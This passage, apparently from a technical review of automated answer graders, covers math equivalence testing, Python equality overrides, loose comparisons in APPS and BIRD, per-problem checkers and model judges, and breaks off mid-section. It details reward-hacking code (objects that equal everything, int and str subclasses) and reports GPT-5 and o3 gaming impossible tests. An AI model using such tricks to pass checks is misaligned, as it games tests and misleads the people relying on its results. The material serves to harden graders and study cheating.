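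Nguyen, Hui and Fong used this idea to build a grader for students' answers, which they presented at IJCAI in 2013 in *Probabilistic Equivalence Verification Approach for Automatic Mathematical Solution Assessment*. They report that it produces no false negatives, has a small probability of false positives, and outperformed the equivalence checks in Maple and Mathematica. Equal expressions agree at every point where both have a value, so the method doesn't reject them, but it can accept unequal expressions because they may agree at some points by chance.

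#### The error bound for polynomials

For polynomials, the probability of a chance agreement has a simple bound, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Kim and Tan (2026), in *Formalization of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, who wrote a computer-checked proof, note that several researchers have independent claims to it. Let *f* be the difference between the two answers. If *f* is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most *d*, and the grader draws each variable's value independently and uniformly from a finite set *S*, then

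$$\Pr[f = 0] \le \frac{d}{|S|}$$

With one variable, this holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots. *Testing Polynomial Equality* (2017) extends it to several variables by induction. If *k* is the highest power of one variable in *f*, the coefficient of that power is a polynomial in the other variables with degree at most *d* − *k*, so it vanishes with probability at most (*d* − *k*)/|*S*|. If it doesn't vanish, *f* becomes a polynomial of degree *k* in the one remaining variable, which is zero with probability at most *k*/|*S*|. These bounds add up to *d*/|*S*|.

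Repeating the test with *m* independent draws reduces the bound to

$$\left(\frac{d}{|S|}\right)^m$$

Suppose the reference is `3x^2` and the model answers `x^3 + 2x`. Their difference is *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), so they agree only at 0, 1 and 2. If the grader compares them at a random whole number from 0 to 99, it wrongly accepts the answer with probability 3%. Two independent draws reduce this to 0.09%, and five to about 1 in 41 million.

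#### Where the bound fails

The bound assumes polynomials and exact arithmetic. It extends to fractions of polynomials if the grader multiplies out the denominators and avoids points where they are zero. It does not cover sines, absolute values or other functions that can be zero at many points. For example, sin(π*x*) is zero at every whole number, so a grader that samples only whole numbers will always accept `x^2 + \sin(\pi x)` for `x^2`. A grader that samples only positive numbers will always accept `x` for `|x|`.

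Danilov and Turuntaev derived a different bound for smooth functions of one variable. Computers represent only finitely many numbers in an interval. If there are *M* of them and the difference is zero at *k*, the probability that *m* distinct random points all miss the error is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{k-i}{M-i}$$

A standard 64-bit format has about 3 × 10¹⁵ numbers between 10 and 15. Even if two different functions agreed at a million points between 10 and 20, the probability that ten samples would fail to separate them would be below e⁻²⁰⁰. Danilov and Turuntaev identify rapidly oscillating functions as the main exception and argue that a student's honest mistake would hardly ever come so close to the right answer. That argument is weaker for a model in training, because training rewards any answer that passes, however unnatural it looks.

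Their formula also leaves out rounding. At every sample between 10 and 20, a 64-bit calculation gives the same value for *x* and *x* + 10⁻²⁰, although the two are never equal. Rounding can also give equal expressions slightly different values, so the grader needs a tolerance, and the guarantee of no false negatives then depends on a good choice of tolerance. MathCheck, a tool that checks students' working, uses exact fractions where it can and otherwise tracks the possible rounding error. Its developers say rounding can make it miss a real error but never report a false one.

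Testing more points doesn't catch answers that restate the question. The unevaluated derivative of sin(cos *x*) equals the reference answer everywhere, and the unevaluated sum from 1 to 100 has no free variable to sample.

### Checking the form of the answer

A grader must check the form of an answer as well as its value to reject one that restates the question. STACK's documentation treats form and value as separate properties because a student's expression can equal the reference without being expanded or simplified as the teacher asked.

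A grader can use a narrower definition of equality. STACK has a test that allows only reordering and regrouping of sums and products. It accepts `3 + x` for `x + 3`, but it doesn't add up a series or expand brackets, so it rejects `36-4x^2` for `4(3-x)(3+x)`. It also rejects `-4(x - 3)(x + 3)`, the correct factorization in *MARIO Eval*. For factoring tasks, it would be better to keep the algebraic test and also check that the answer is a product whose factors can't be factored further.

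Designers can also restrict which operators an answer may contain. After parsing the answer, the grader would search it for sums, integrals, derivatives and limits, and reject it if it contained one that the task did not allow. This check has to run before any evaluation. STACK's `AlgEquivNouns` test, for instance, can leave a derivative unevaluated if it is entered in a special form, but it evaluates the ordinary form. Plain arithmetic needs more care because SymPy normally turns `37*48` into 1776 as it builds the expression, so a later search would find no multiplication.

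The permitted operators have to vary between problems. A model asked to multiply 37 by 48 shouldn't get credit for answering `37*48`, but `2^{100} - 1` is an acceptable count of the non-empty subsets of a 100-element set. Some integrals have no closed form, so the best answer to a problem involving one may contain an integral sign. A grader could allow only the operators that appear in the reference answer, which needs no labeling but would reject `2^{10}` when the reference is `1024`.

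Declaring the expected type of answer resolves many ambiguities between points, intervals, sets and equations. SOWISO's *Evaluation type eval interval* explains that exercise authors on the teaching platform can choose between a check that accepts interval notation and one that accepts only equations and inequalities. Requiring an interval makes the student find the endpoints.

*MARIO Eval* infers the answers' type and applies a comparison written for that type. On 5,000 MATH problems, its verdicts agreed with human judgments 97.23% of the time, compared with 86.08% to 92.51% for three older graders. With GPT-3.5 as a fallback, agreement rose to 98.59%. These figures count false positives and false negatives together. Like the fallback in OpenJarvis, this one can only overturn rejections.

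Declaring the answer's type won't by itself catch every restated question. The sum from 1 to 100 is a real number, just as 5050 is, so designers who expect a number must also specify whether an unevaluated expression counts. They can test the grader before training by submitting each problem's own expression, equation or inequality as the answer. If the grader accepts it, the form check is missing or too loose.

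## Returned objects that define their own equality

Unlike the math graders in the preceding sections, which compare text that a model wrote, a code grader often compares a Python object that the submission created. A Python class can define what `==` means for its objects, so a submission can return an *equality override*, an object whose code determines the result of the equality test. The model doesn't need to know the reference answer, and the same object can pass the equality tests of almost any task.

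### What Python does with `result == expected`

Custom equality has ordinary uses. In mathspp's *237*, two objects each hold the coordinates (2, 3), but Python treats them as unequal because by default it only checks whether they are the same object in memory. Adding an `__eq__` method that compares the coordinates makes them equal. In *PEP 207*, van Rossum and Ascher (2000) proposed letting classes redefine each comparison operator separately, mainly for NumPy users, who wanted a comparison of two arrays to return an array of results. A comparison method may therefore return any value, not just true or false.

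According to the Python documentation's *Data model*, Python evaluates `result == expected` as follows:

1. It normally calls the `__eq__` method of the left operand and passes it the right operand. If the right operand's class is a subclass (a specialized version) of the left operand's class, it calls the right operand's method first.
2. If that method returns the special value `NotImplemented`, meaning that it doesn't handle this pair of operands, Python calls the other operand's method.
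3. If both methods return `NotImplemented`, Python checks whether the two operands are the same object.

The second step makes `1250 == 1250.0` true. The integer's method returns `NotImplemented` for a float, so Python calls the float's method, which compares the values. *Unravelling rich comparison operators* explains that the subclass rule lets a subclass's definition of equality run before its parent class's.

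### An object that equals everything

Suppose a model submits this solution to the `total_cost` task:

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def total_cost(prices):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

The grader runs `assert total_cost([500, 750]) == 1250`. The function ignores the prices and returns an `AlwaysEqual` object. That object is the left operand, so Python calls its `__eq__` method first, with 1250 as `other`. The method returns `True`, so the assertion passes without Python calling the integer's own method.

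Adding more tests of this kind doesn't help. A function that always returns 1250 fails as soon as the grader tries other prices, but this one passes whatever the prices and the expected total are, even in tests the model has never seen.

### Swapped operands and type checks

A designer might try to avoid the override by putting the trusted value first, as in `1250 == result`. This changes which method Python calls first, but not the verdict:

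| Class of the returned object | `result == 1250` | `1250 == result` |
|---|---|---|
| `AlwaysEqual`, unrelated to `int` | The object's method returns `True` | The integer's method returns `NotImplemented`, then the object's returns `True` |
| A subclass of `int` with the same override | The object's method returns `True` | The object's method goes first and returns `True` |

A forum thread, *NotImplemented and operator overloading*, shows the fallback with two classes that print a line whenever Python calls their methods. The left operand's line prints first, then the right operand's.

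Swapping the operands can work if the reference is itself a custom object. If its `__eq__` returns `False` for unfamiliar classes, Python doesn't try the returned object's `__eq__`, and the test fails. But mathspp recommends returning `NotImplemented` in that situation, and if the reference class does so, Python calls the returned object's `__eq__`.

Another common precaution is to check `isinstance(result, int)` before comparing. This rejects `AlwaysEqual`, but it accepts an object of any subclass of `int`, such as this one:

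```python
class Total(int):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

`Total(7)` passes an `isinstance` check for `int` and stores the value 7, but its class defines its own equality method, which makes it equal to 1250. A subclass of `str` can do the same when the grader expects text.

### Other methods under the submission's control

A class can also redefine the `!=` operator through the `__ne__` method, which by default reverses the result of `__eq__`. An `AlwaysEqual` object therefore fails an assertion such as `result != 0`, unless its class also defines `__ne__` to return `True`, so that the object compares as both equal and unequal to everything.

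One puzzle asked for a three-character string that appears more than eight times in the decimal digits of 8²⁸⁸⁸. A model returned the single character `8` as an object of a `str` subclass whose `__len__` method always returned 3. The length check passed because it used the built-in function `len`, which calls that method. The counting check passed because it used the stored character, which occurs hundreds of times in the number's roughly 2,600 digits.

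Clean-up code can remove an equality override by accident. Many graders call `result.strip()` to delete surrounding spaces before comparing strings. If the class of `result` inherits `strip` from `str`, the call returns an ordinary string without the override. But the class can keep the override by defining its own `strip` that returns the same object.

Some comparisons are harder for a returned object to manipulate. `math.isclose`, for instance, converts both arguments to floating-point numbers before comparing them, so a custom object's conversion method has to return a number without receiving the expected one. Set membership depends partly on a hash, a number Python computes for each element, so an object must have the right hash before its `__eq__` method matters. Instances of a class that defines `__eq__` but not `__hash__` can't go into a set at all.

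### Which graders are exposed

The danger arises when the grader compares live objects in the process that ran the submission:

| Grader | What it compares | Exposed to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Python assertions, including pytest suites | The returned object | Yes |
| A puzzle's checking function | The returned object | Yes |
| A programming-contest grader | Printed text | No |
| A grader that receives the answer as JSON in another process | Plain data | No |

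Printing removes the override because the printed text doesn't carry the object's methods. By default, an `AlwaysEqual` object prints as its class name and memory address, which won't match `1250`. The class could define a different printed form, but it would have to print the right answer to pass.

Whether a programming problem is vulnerable to equality overrides therefore depends on its test format. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) adapted problems from the LiveCodeBench coding benchmark and replaced tests on a program's input and output streams with unit tests. This better resembled ordinary software work, but it also made equality overrides possible.

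Peters's *__eq__ and __ne__* (2003), part of a mailing-list discussion, compares Python's operators with those of C++, where a class can also overload `==`. C++ offers some protection when the task fixes the return type, because a function that must return an `int` gives the grader a plain integer, whatever classes it uses internally.

### ImpossibleBench

Ordinary benchmarks can't easily show how often models use such tricks, because a passing result may be either a real solution or an exploit. Zhong and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making tests that no correct solution could pass. They started from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in one of two ways:

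- A *one-off* change replaces one expected value, so `assert f(2) == 4` becomes `assert f(2) == 5`.
- A *conflicting* change keeps the original assertion and adds the contradictory one, so `f(2)` must equal both 4 and 5.

Under the prompt, the model had to follow the written specification, stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and leave the tests unmodified. A pass therefore violated the instructions, so the pass rate was the cheating rate. For SWE-bench, the team discarded altered tests that accepted either the original correct fix or unchanged code, which left 349 tasks in each version. The team did not check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions.

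#### Four ways to pass

The team found four strategies in the passing attempts: modifying the tests, overloading comparison operators, recording extra state so that the same call gives different results, and treating particular tests as special cases. Claude Opus 4 then assigned each passing transcript to one of these categories. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, each strategy accounted for more than 14% of the passing transcripts from GPT-5 and from o3. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified the tests in more than 79% of their passing transcripts.

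In one solution, GPT-5 overrode equality to pass an impossible test for Django, a framework for building websites. The test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in a new class that compared normally with other objects of that class but returned `True` for any string, so both assertions passed. In a real application, any later check of that error code against a string would also succeed, even if the string was the wrong code.

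Another Django test required two fields of a database model to be unequal at first and equal later, with a less-than comparison in between. The o3 model rewrote the less-than method so that it set a hidden flag on both fields. Once the flag was set, the equality method ignored the difference between them.

The 14% figure depends heavily on the kind of test. A conflicting test requires one value to equal two different values, which an ordinary integer or string can't do. A one-off test can be passed by returning the wrong value for a single input, and on those SWE-bench tasks the OpenAI models mostly used special cases. The figure also counts only passing attempts. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with the full set of tools, so 14% of those passes would mean an override in about one attempt in thirteen. The result is good evidence that models can find the trick without any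 training in the experiment, but it does not show how often they use it on tasks they can solve.

#### Test access and instructions

Making the tests read-only prevented models from editing them. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not eliminate overrides or special cases. An override is part of the submitted code, so the grader accepts it even when the test files are unchanged.

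Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also somewhat lowered performance on the original benchmark. `AlwaysEqual` would still pass a hidden equality test as easily as a visible one. Hiding the tests probably worked because the models no longer saw the contradiction that prompted them to cheat, and because most of the other tricks require knowing what the tests contain. It protects less well against a model that has learned in training that always-equal objects are rewarded.

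Instructions also had large effects. These are GPT-5's cheating rates on conflicting tests, counting all four strategies:

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a person | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A second model reading the transcripts caught 86–89% of cheating attempts on LiveCodeBench, but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks, where models sometimes justified the altered behavior as "backward compatibility".

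#### Are contradictory tests a fair measure?

In *CheatBench*, a later benchmark of cheating by AI agents, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that inconsistent tests can prompt an agent to repair the test and say so openly. They also argue that an obviously impossible task leaves the agent unsure what the user wants, and they design their own tasks to look achievable.

This objection is strongest for edited tests, since fixing faulty tests is often part of a programmer's job. It is weaker for GPT-5's error code. A comment in that code openly described what the method did, but making a value equal to every string repairs neither the test nor the program.

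### Newer models

More recent Claude models still cheat on these tasks. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 348 of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, keeping the benchmark's instructions against cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated in 28–30% of runs, and Fable 5 in 18%. Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks in the 2025 experiments, although the two papers' set-ups differ.

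Across the five models, 67% of the cheating runs edited the tests. The remaining third, about 9% of all runs, includes every other strategy, so overrides can't have been more common than that.

Liang and colleagues also gave the models notes the models had written during ten earlier sessions of legitimate test repair. The notes often recorded a rule such as updating the test whenever it disagreed with the code. With these notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's barely changed. Test editing accounted for the increase, rising from 18% to 36% of all runs, while the other strategies fell slightly, to about 7%. A habit learned from honest repairs seems to make models edit more tests without making overrides more common.

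Research on newer models from other companies provides less evidence about this trick. Gomez tested eight 2026 models on problems with defective checkers and found cheating in 23.6% of attempts. A written policy and a tool for reporting defects together reduced this to 5.3%. Gomez counted hardcoded answers and edited test files, so neither rate measures equality overrides.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, list objects that always compare as equal as one of three known ways to fool a pytest-based grader, though the models they trained mostly used the other two.

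### Repairs and what they leave open

#### Exact type checks

The smallest repair is to require the exact type:

`assert type(result) is int and result == 1250`

This rejects both `AlwaysEqual` and `Total(7)`. It also rejects some correct answers, such as a NumPy integer with the value 1250, so the grader needs a list of permitted types.

The grader must also check the type of every element, at every level of a list or other container, before it compares anything. A list holding one `AlwaysEqual` object has exactly the type `list`, and it equals `[1250]` because Python compares lists element by element. Even these checks can fail, because the submission has already run in the same process and could have replaced the functions that the grader relies on.

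Calling the integer's method directly, as in `int.__eq__(1250, result)`, also bypasses the override. For `Total(7)`, it compares 1250 with the stored value 7 and returns `False`. But for an object that isn't an integer, it returns `NotImplemented`. According to the Python documentation, `NotImplemented` counted as true before version 3.14, but using it as a condition now raises an error. On older versions, `assert int.__eq__(1250, "wrong")` therefore passes, so the grader must check that the method returns exactly `True`.

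#### Conversion to plain data

A grader can instead convert the returned object to text or numbers before comparing it. The conversion must come first because `==` passes the reference answer to the object's `__eq__` method. The object could save that answer and return it when the grader later converts the object.

Some conversions don't produce plain data. Python's `str(result)` calls the object's `__str__` method, which may return an object of a `str` subclass with its own `__eq__`. Comparing that object with `"1250"` still runs the custom equality method. JSON is safer for simple answers because Python's standard JSON encoder raises an error for `AlwaysEqual` and writes `Total(7)` as `7`. However, JSON can't represent every Python value, and it turns tuples into lists, which some tasks need to distinguish.

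Conversion also runs code from the submission if the object defines its own conversion methods. If the reference answer is in the same process, that code could search for it and return a copy.

#### A separate trusted process

The strongest of these repairs splits the test between two processes. The first receives the test inputs, runs the submission and sends back plain data. Only the second holds the reference answers, and it compares them with that data without ever loading the submitted code. Running the whole test in a single separate process is not enough, because the override would still run in the same process as the assertion.

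Loading data in Python's `pickle` format can recreate custom objects and run code, so using it could let the submission's objects or code into the trusted process. JSON and plain text don't have this problem.

For auditing, Hu and colleagues used a strict grader that doesn't run pytest. It loads the solution in an isolated subprocess, calls the function and compares normalized text, so an object's equality method has no effect. Because a text comparison can reject correct answers, they counted a submission as a confirmed exploit only if it passed the ordinary grader, failed the strict one and contained code for a known exploit. These conditions exclude submissions that failed the strict grader only because of formatting, and those with suspicious code that never affected the result.

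A separate comparison still accepts a function that special-cases the tested inputs, since the function returns ordinary values. This approach is also hard to apply to software such as Django, whose tests examine how objects behave. Reducing each test to an input and a printed output would lose much of what the test is meant to check.

#### When the grader must compare live objects

Banning custom `__eq__` methods would remove many overrides, but it would also reject legitimate classes like the one for coordinates. In the o3 example, equality between fields was part of the behavior under test.

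A simpler precaution is to add comparisons that should fail. After checking that an error code equals the expected string, the grader can check that it doesn't equal a random decoy string. GPT-5's wrapper would fail this check because it equals every string. The decoy must have the same type as the reference, because the wrapper doesn't equal an integer and would pass if the decoy were one. The test must also use `not (result == decoy)` instead of `result != decoy`, because a class can define `!=` separately from `==`.

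Such decoys catch overrides that make an object equal to everything, but not o3's fields, whose equality changed only after a particular comparison. A model with information about the decoys could also write an object that returned `True` only for the first value it was compared with. If the grader must compare live objects, it should also flag new or altered comparison methods for review, ideally by someone who knows how equality should work for that class.

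## Loose comparison of lists, tables and printed output

A grader can accept a wrong answer even when the submission returns plain data with no equality override. If the answer is a list, a table or several lines of text, whoever writes the grader must decide whether order, repetition, layout and type are part of the answer. Many graders ignore some of these to avoid rejecting correct answers over arbitrary differences, but some tasks are meant to test them.

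### What a looser comparison ignores

A grader can compare two lists in three ways. As lists, they match if they have the same items in the same order. As *multisets*, they match if each item appears the same number of times, in any order. (Programmers often do this by sorting both lists first.) As sets, they match if the same items appear at all. With the reference `[2, 2, 3]`, the results are:

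| Answer | As lists | As multisets | As sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[3, 2, 2]` | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| `[2, 3]` | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

Tables, printed text and Python values have similar looser comparisons. Each one suits some tasks and lets wrong answers through on others:

| Comparison | What it ignores | A task where this is harmless | A task where a wrong answer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
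| List as a set | Order, repetition | Name the countries that border France | Factor 12 into primes: `2, 3` passes for `2, 2, 3` |
| Table as a set of rows | Sorting, duplicate rows | List the cities that have a branch | Rank all branches by sales |
| Printed text split on whitespace | Line breaks, indentation | Print ten numbers | Print a matrix with two rows and three columns |
| Python's `==` | The difference between `True`, `1` and `1.0` | Average 4 and 6: `5` or `5.0` | Convert the text `true` to a Python value: `1` passes |

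In the matrix task, a program that prints three rows of two numbers passes once the grader removes line breaks, because the six numbers are the expected ones in the expected order. The result in the table's last row occurs because Python treats `True` as the integer 1. The same rule applies inside containers, so `[True, False] == [1, 0]` is true.

### The APPS test script

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, introduced a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems, which it grades by running the model's code on test cases. When a program prints its answer, the APPS test script uses a rule cascade, so passing any one rule is enough. Leaving out minor variants, the rules are:

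1. **Text.** Delete blank lines and the spaces at the ends of lines, then compare the lines in order.
2. **Numbers.** If every line is a single number, compare the numbers in order with NumPy's `allclose` at its default tolerance.
3. **Sets.** Turn each line into a set of words, then compare the two sets of lines.
4. **Rounded sets.** Do the same after rounding every number to three decimal places.

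The third rule is right for some problems, such as listing the connections in an undirected network, where the lines can come in any order and `1 2` means the same as `2 1`.

Now suppose the task is to sort the numbers 3, 1 and 2 and print them on one line. The reference is `1 2 3`, and a faulty program prints the numbers unsorted:

| Rule | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | `3 1 2` with `1 2 3` | Fails |
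| Numbers | Nothing, because `3 1 2` is not a single number | Fails |
| Sets | {1, 2, 3} with {1, 2, 3} | Passes |

More tests of this kind wouldn't expose the program, because an unsorted list always contains the same numbers as the sorted one.

Yes-or-no problems are even easier to pass. Contest problems often put several cases in one test input (439 of the 500 problems in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) do), and the program prints one line for each. With ten cases, 1,022 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers contain both `YES` and `NO`, and the set rule treats them all as identical. A program that prints `YES` and then `NO`, without reading the input, therefore passes any test whose reference contains both words. It fails any test whose correct answers are all `YES` or all `NO`, so it solves a problem only if the problem has no such test.

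The other rules have gaps too:

- The text rule deletes indentation, so a program asked to draw a centred pyramid of asterisks can print every row against the left margin.
- The number rule's tolerance grows with the answer. Many contest problems ask for a count modulo 1,000,000,007, and if the correct answer is 500 million, the rule accepts errors of up to 5,000.
- The rounding rule accepts `0` when the correct probability is `0.0004`, although the number rule has already rejected it.

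For problems that ask for a function, the script compares the returned value with the stored answer using `==`. If the stored answer is a list, it also accepts a value equal to the list's first element. This helps if the dataset has wrapped the answer in an extra list, but the script applies the same rule when the list itself is the answer. If the task is to return the primes up to 5 and the stored answer is `[2, 3, 5]`, a function that returns `2` passes.

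The script saves its verdicts but not which comparison rule produced each one, so we can't tell from its results how often these gaps affect a verdict. The gaps may also extend beyond the original benchmark, because Hugging Face offers an APPS metric that calls a function of the same name from its own copy of the test file.

### Why a fallback can't remove a false positive

The rules in a cascade are joined by "or". If rule *i* has the accepted set *A*ᵢ, the accepted set of the whole cascade is the union

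$$A = A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_k$$

Adding a rule can only enlarge this set, so it may add false positives but can't remove any. If *f*ᵢ is the false-positive rate of rule *i* on its own, the rate *f* of the cascade satisfies

$$\max_i f_i \;\le\; f \;\le\; \sum_i f_i$$

For example, three rules with false-positive rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 4% give a cascade with a rate between 4% and 4.6%. The cascade is at least as weak as its weakest rule, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. For a strict rule to block an output that a looser rule accepts, the designer must join it to the others with "and". That reduces false positives but can add false negatives.

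The value of a fallback rule depends on the outputs that only it accepts. A developer can find these by recording which rule accepted each output, then review them by hand. If 40 of 50 such outputs are correct, the fallback has removed 40 false negatives and added 10 false positives.

Storing several reference answers has the same effect as adding rules. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues' *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (2026) compares a database query with every stored reference query and keeps the highest score. This is safe if the references are right and the comparison is exact. With a weak comparison, each new reference can add false positives. To save money, the toolkit also skips its language-model judge when a relaxed comparison finds a match, so the judge can't overturn that match.

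### Comparing database results

Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a model can turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Many queries can answer the same question, so graders usually run the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compare the results. Researchers call the share of matches *execution accuracy*.

BIRD, a widely used benchmark of this kind, makes the comparison in one line. The code for Xie, Wu and Zhou's *MAG-SQL* (2024), a text-to-SQL system, includes a copy:

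`set(predicted_res) == set(ground_truth_res)`

BIRD turns each query's list of result rows into a set, which discards the row order and any duplicate rows. Royer, Oester and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap*, give the example "List the top three clients by spending, in order." BIRD accepts the right three clients in the wrong order. If the question asks for all clients ranked by spending, a query that doesn't sort them also passes.

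Duplicates matter when each row stands for a separate event. Suppose a question asks for the amount of every payment, and the payments are 20, 20 and 50. A query that uses `DISTINCT`, the SQL keyword for removing duplicates, returns only 20 and 50. A grader that ignores duplicates passes this query, although the amounts it returns add up to 70 instead of 90. The grader also passes a query that mistakenly lists every payment twice.

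The same code includes a script for Spider, an older benchmark, which makes different choices:

| Difference from the reference result | BIRD script | Spider script |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in another order | Accepts | Rejects if the reference query sorts |
| A row repeated | Accepts | Rejects |
| Columns swapped | Rejects | Accepts |
| An extra column | Rejects | Rejects |

Accepting swapped columns is harmless for names and ages, which nobody would confuse, but risky for home goals and away goals, because the swapped table looks plausible and reverses every score. Spider's script also deletes `DISTINCT` from both queries by default before running them, so the faulty payments query passes there as well.

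*Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) describes BIRD as ignoring column order, but BIRD's script keeps each row's values in order. The paper also criticizes benchmarks for often not stating such choices clearly, so that people have to work them out from the code.

Some newer benchmarks compare tables more strictly, and others more loosely. *UniQL* (2026) compares rows in order if the query sorts them, and otherwise ignores order but counts duplicates. *ABISS* (2026) accepts rows and columns in any order. It also accepts extra columns if they don't change the answer, because models often include a harmless count or identifier. Without that condition, a model asked for a customer's phone number could pass by returning every column in the customer's row, without knowing which one held the number.

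### Weak comparison or too little data

A wrong query can pass because the comparison ignores a difference between the results, or because the test database is too small to produce a difference. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, give an example of the second problem. One query lists the names of all dogs, and another lists only the names of dogs younger than 10. If the database has no older dogs, the results are identical, and even the strictest comparison accepts the wrong query. Two unrelated queries also match if both return nothing.

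Ascoli and colleagues tested nine models on Spider and BIRD and found false-positive rates as high as 23.0% for execution accuracy. They used the original, stricter comparison because BIRD's version ignores order and duplicates, which could produce even more false positives. The 23.0% is therefore mainly evidence of too little test data.

For the comparison itself, the published figures count questions at risk instead of wrong verdicts:

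| Benchmark | Questions at risk | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | The question asks for a ranked result | 13.4% |
| Spider | The reference query sorts the rows without limiting their number | About 1% |
| Spider | The reference query uses `DISTINCT` | About 7% |

The first figure comes from Royer and colleagues and the other two from Renggli and colleagues. The false-positive rates from ignoring order or duplicates are probably well below these shares. A one-row answer can't be in the wrong order, and Renggli and colleagues found that very few of the `DISTINCT` questions specifically asked for unique results. A false positive also requires the model to make the particular mistake that the comparison ignores.

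BIRD's comparison also rejects many correct results. Royer and colleagues converted BIRD's reference queries to another format and back, then compared the results with the originals. BIRD's rule accepted 83.1% of them on the original database system, while *DF-Match*, their own comparison, accepted 97.1%. Since each pair was meant to be the same query, most of the gap is probably due to BIRD's rule rejecting correct results. *FLEX*, which replaces the comparison with a language model, raised scores by more than 2.6 points on average, mainly because of faults in the benchmarks' annotations.

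The two causes of false positives need different fixes. Renggli and colleagues describe a method that adds at least four altered copies of each database, and *SpotIt* (2025) uses formal verification to look for a database on which the two queries give different results. Either approach could expose the query about young dogs, but if the grader still compares sets, neither would catch the three clients in the wrong order, because the sets match on every database.

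DF-Match repairs the comparison by choosing a rule for each question, using a language model to determine whether order matters and whether the number of rows is fixed. If order matters, DF-Match compares the results row by row but lets tied rows trade places. In 103 cases where DF-Match and BIRD's rule disagreed, human annotators sided with DF-Match 99 times. This isn't a false-positive rate, because BIRD's rule was the stricter of the two in some cases and the looser in others. Two of the paper's authors did the annotation, although they didn't know which kind of system had produced each query.

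DF-Match can still accept wrong answers. Its classifier averaged 93.4% accuracy across ordered and unordered questions. If it labels a ranking question as unordered, DF-Match ignores the order. DF-Match also ignores differences in duplicates caused by `DISTINCT`, so the faulty payments query would probably still pass.

### A checker for each problem

Some problems have several correct answers, and no general comparison with a single reference can grade them correctly. For example, a problem might ask for the numbers 1 to 4 in an order where no two neighbours differ by 1. The only solutions are `2 4 1 3` and `3 1 4 2`. If the reference is the first, an exact comparison rejects the second. A set comparison accepts all 24 orderings, 22 of which are wrong.

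Programming contests solve this with a *special judge* or *checker*, a program written for one problem that tests whether an output meets that problem's requirements. This one needs two conditions:

```python
def check(n, answer):
    uses_each_once = sorted(answer) == list(range(1, n + 1))
    no_close_pair = all(abs(a - b) > 1
                        for a, b in zip(answer, answer[1:]))
    return uses_each_once and no_close_pair
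```

The checker accepts both solutions and rejects the other 22 orderings. A checker may still need the reference answer. In a shortest-route task, for example, it can test whether the printed route is valid, but it needs the best possible length to determine whether a shorter route exists. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a standard for contest problems, also lets the checker exchange data with a running submission.

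Many problems need a checker like this. *CodeElo* (2025) found that 30 of 100 randomly chosen contest problems needed one, and *CodeContests+* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have several valid outputs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* avoids the errors, but only by excluding this large class of problems entirely from its benchmark.

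Writing thousands of checkers by hand takes a lot of work, so several teams have had language models write them. In *CodeContests+*, a model reads the problem and looks for hints such as "output any one of them". If there are several valid answers, the model writes a checker. Otherwise, it picks a ready-made one, such as a comparison for whole numbers, decimals or plain text. *Solvita* (2026) tells the model not to use the reference answer. The checker must compute the answer itself by a slow but simple method or test the output against the problem's requirements. Errors in the reference answer therefore don't affect the checker, but the slow method is practical only for small inputs.

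A checker written by a model can also be weak. If it left out the first condition in the code above, it would accept `1 3 1 3`. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) had models write checkers for 700 problems, then review and repair them. The review raised the pass rate by 27.5%, which suggests that many first drafts were faulty. But if the pass rate measures how many correct solutions a checker accepts, it is poor evidence against false positives, because a checker that accepted everything would score perfectly.

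*AutoCode* (2025) tests checkers on wrong outputs as well. A model writes 40 test cases, each pairing a plausible but possibly wrong output with the verdict it should receive. The model then writes three checkers, and the system keeps the one that performs best on those cases. Since the model writes both the cases and the checkers, both may contain the same misreading of the problem, which the test would miss.

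*CodeHacker* (2026) searches for flaws more directly. It gives a model the problem and the checker's code and asks for an invalid output that the checker accepts or a valid one that it rejects. An output like `1 3 1 3` would prove the checker is weak, and the developer could add the missing condition before using the checker to score or train a model.

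## Language models as judges of whether two answers match

Most of the comparisons described so far follow written rules, and a rule covers only the answer forms its author expected. Many developers therefore use a language model to decide whether an answer matches. This model, called a *judge*, takes the reference answer, the output (or the answer extracted from it) and usually the question, and returns yes or no. It can accept "sodium chloride" for `NaCl`, or "180 minutes" for "3 hours", without anyone writing a rule for chemical names or units of time.

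### The correct answers that rules miss

Huang and colleagues measured the recall of three rule-based graders on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open model of early 2025:

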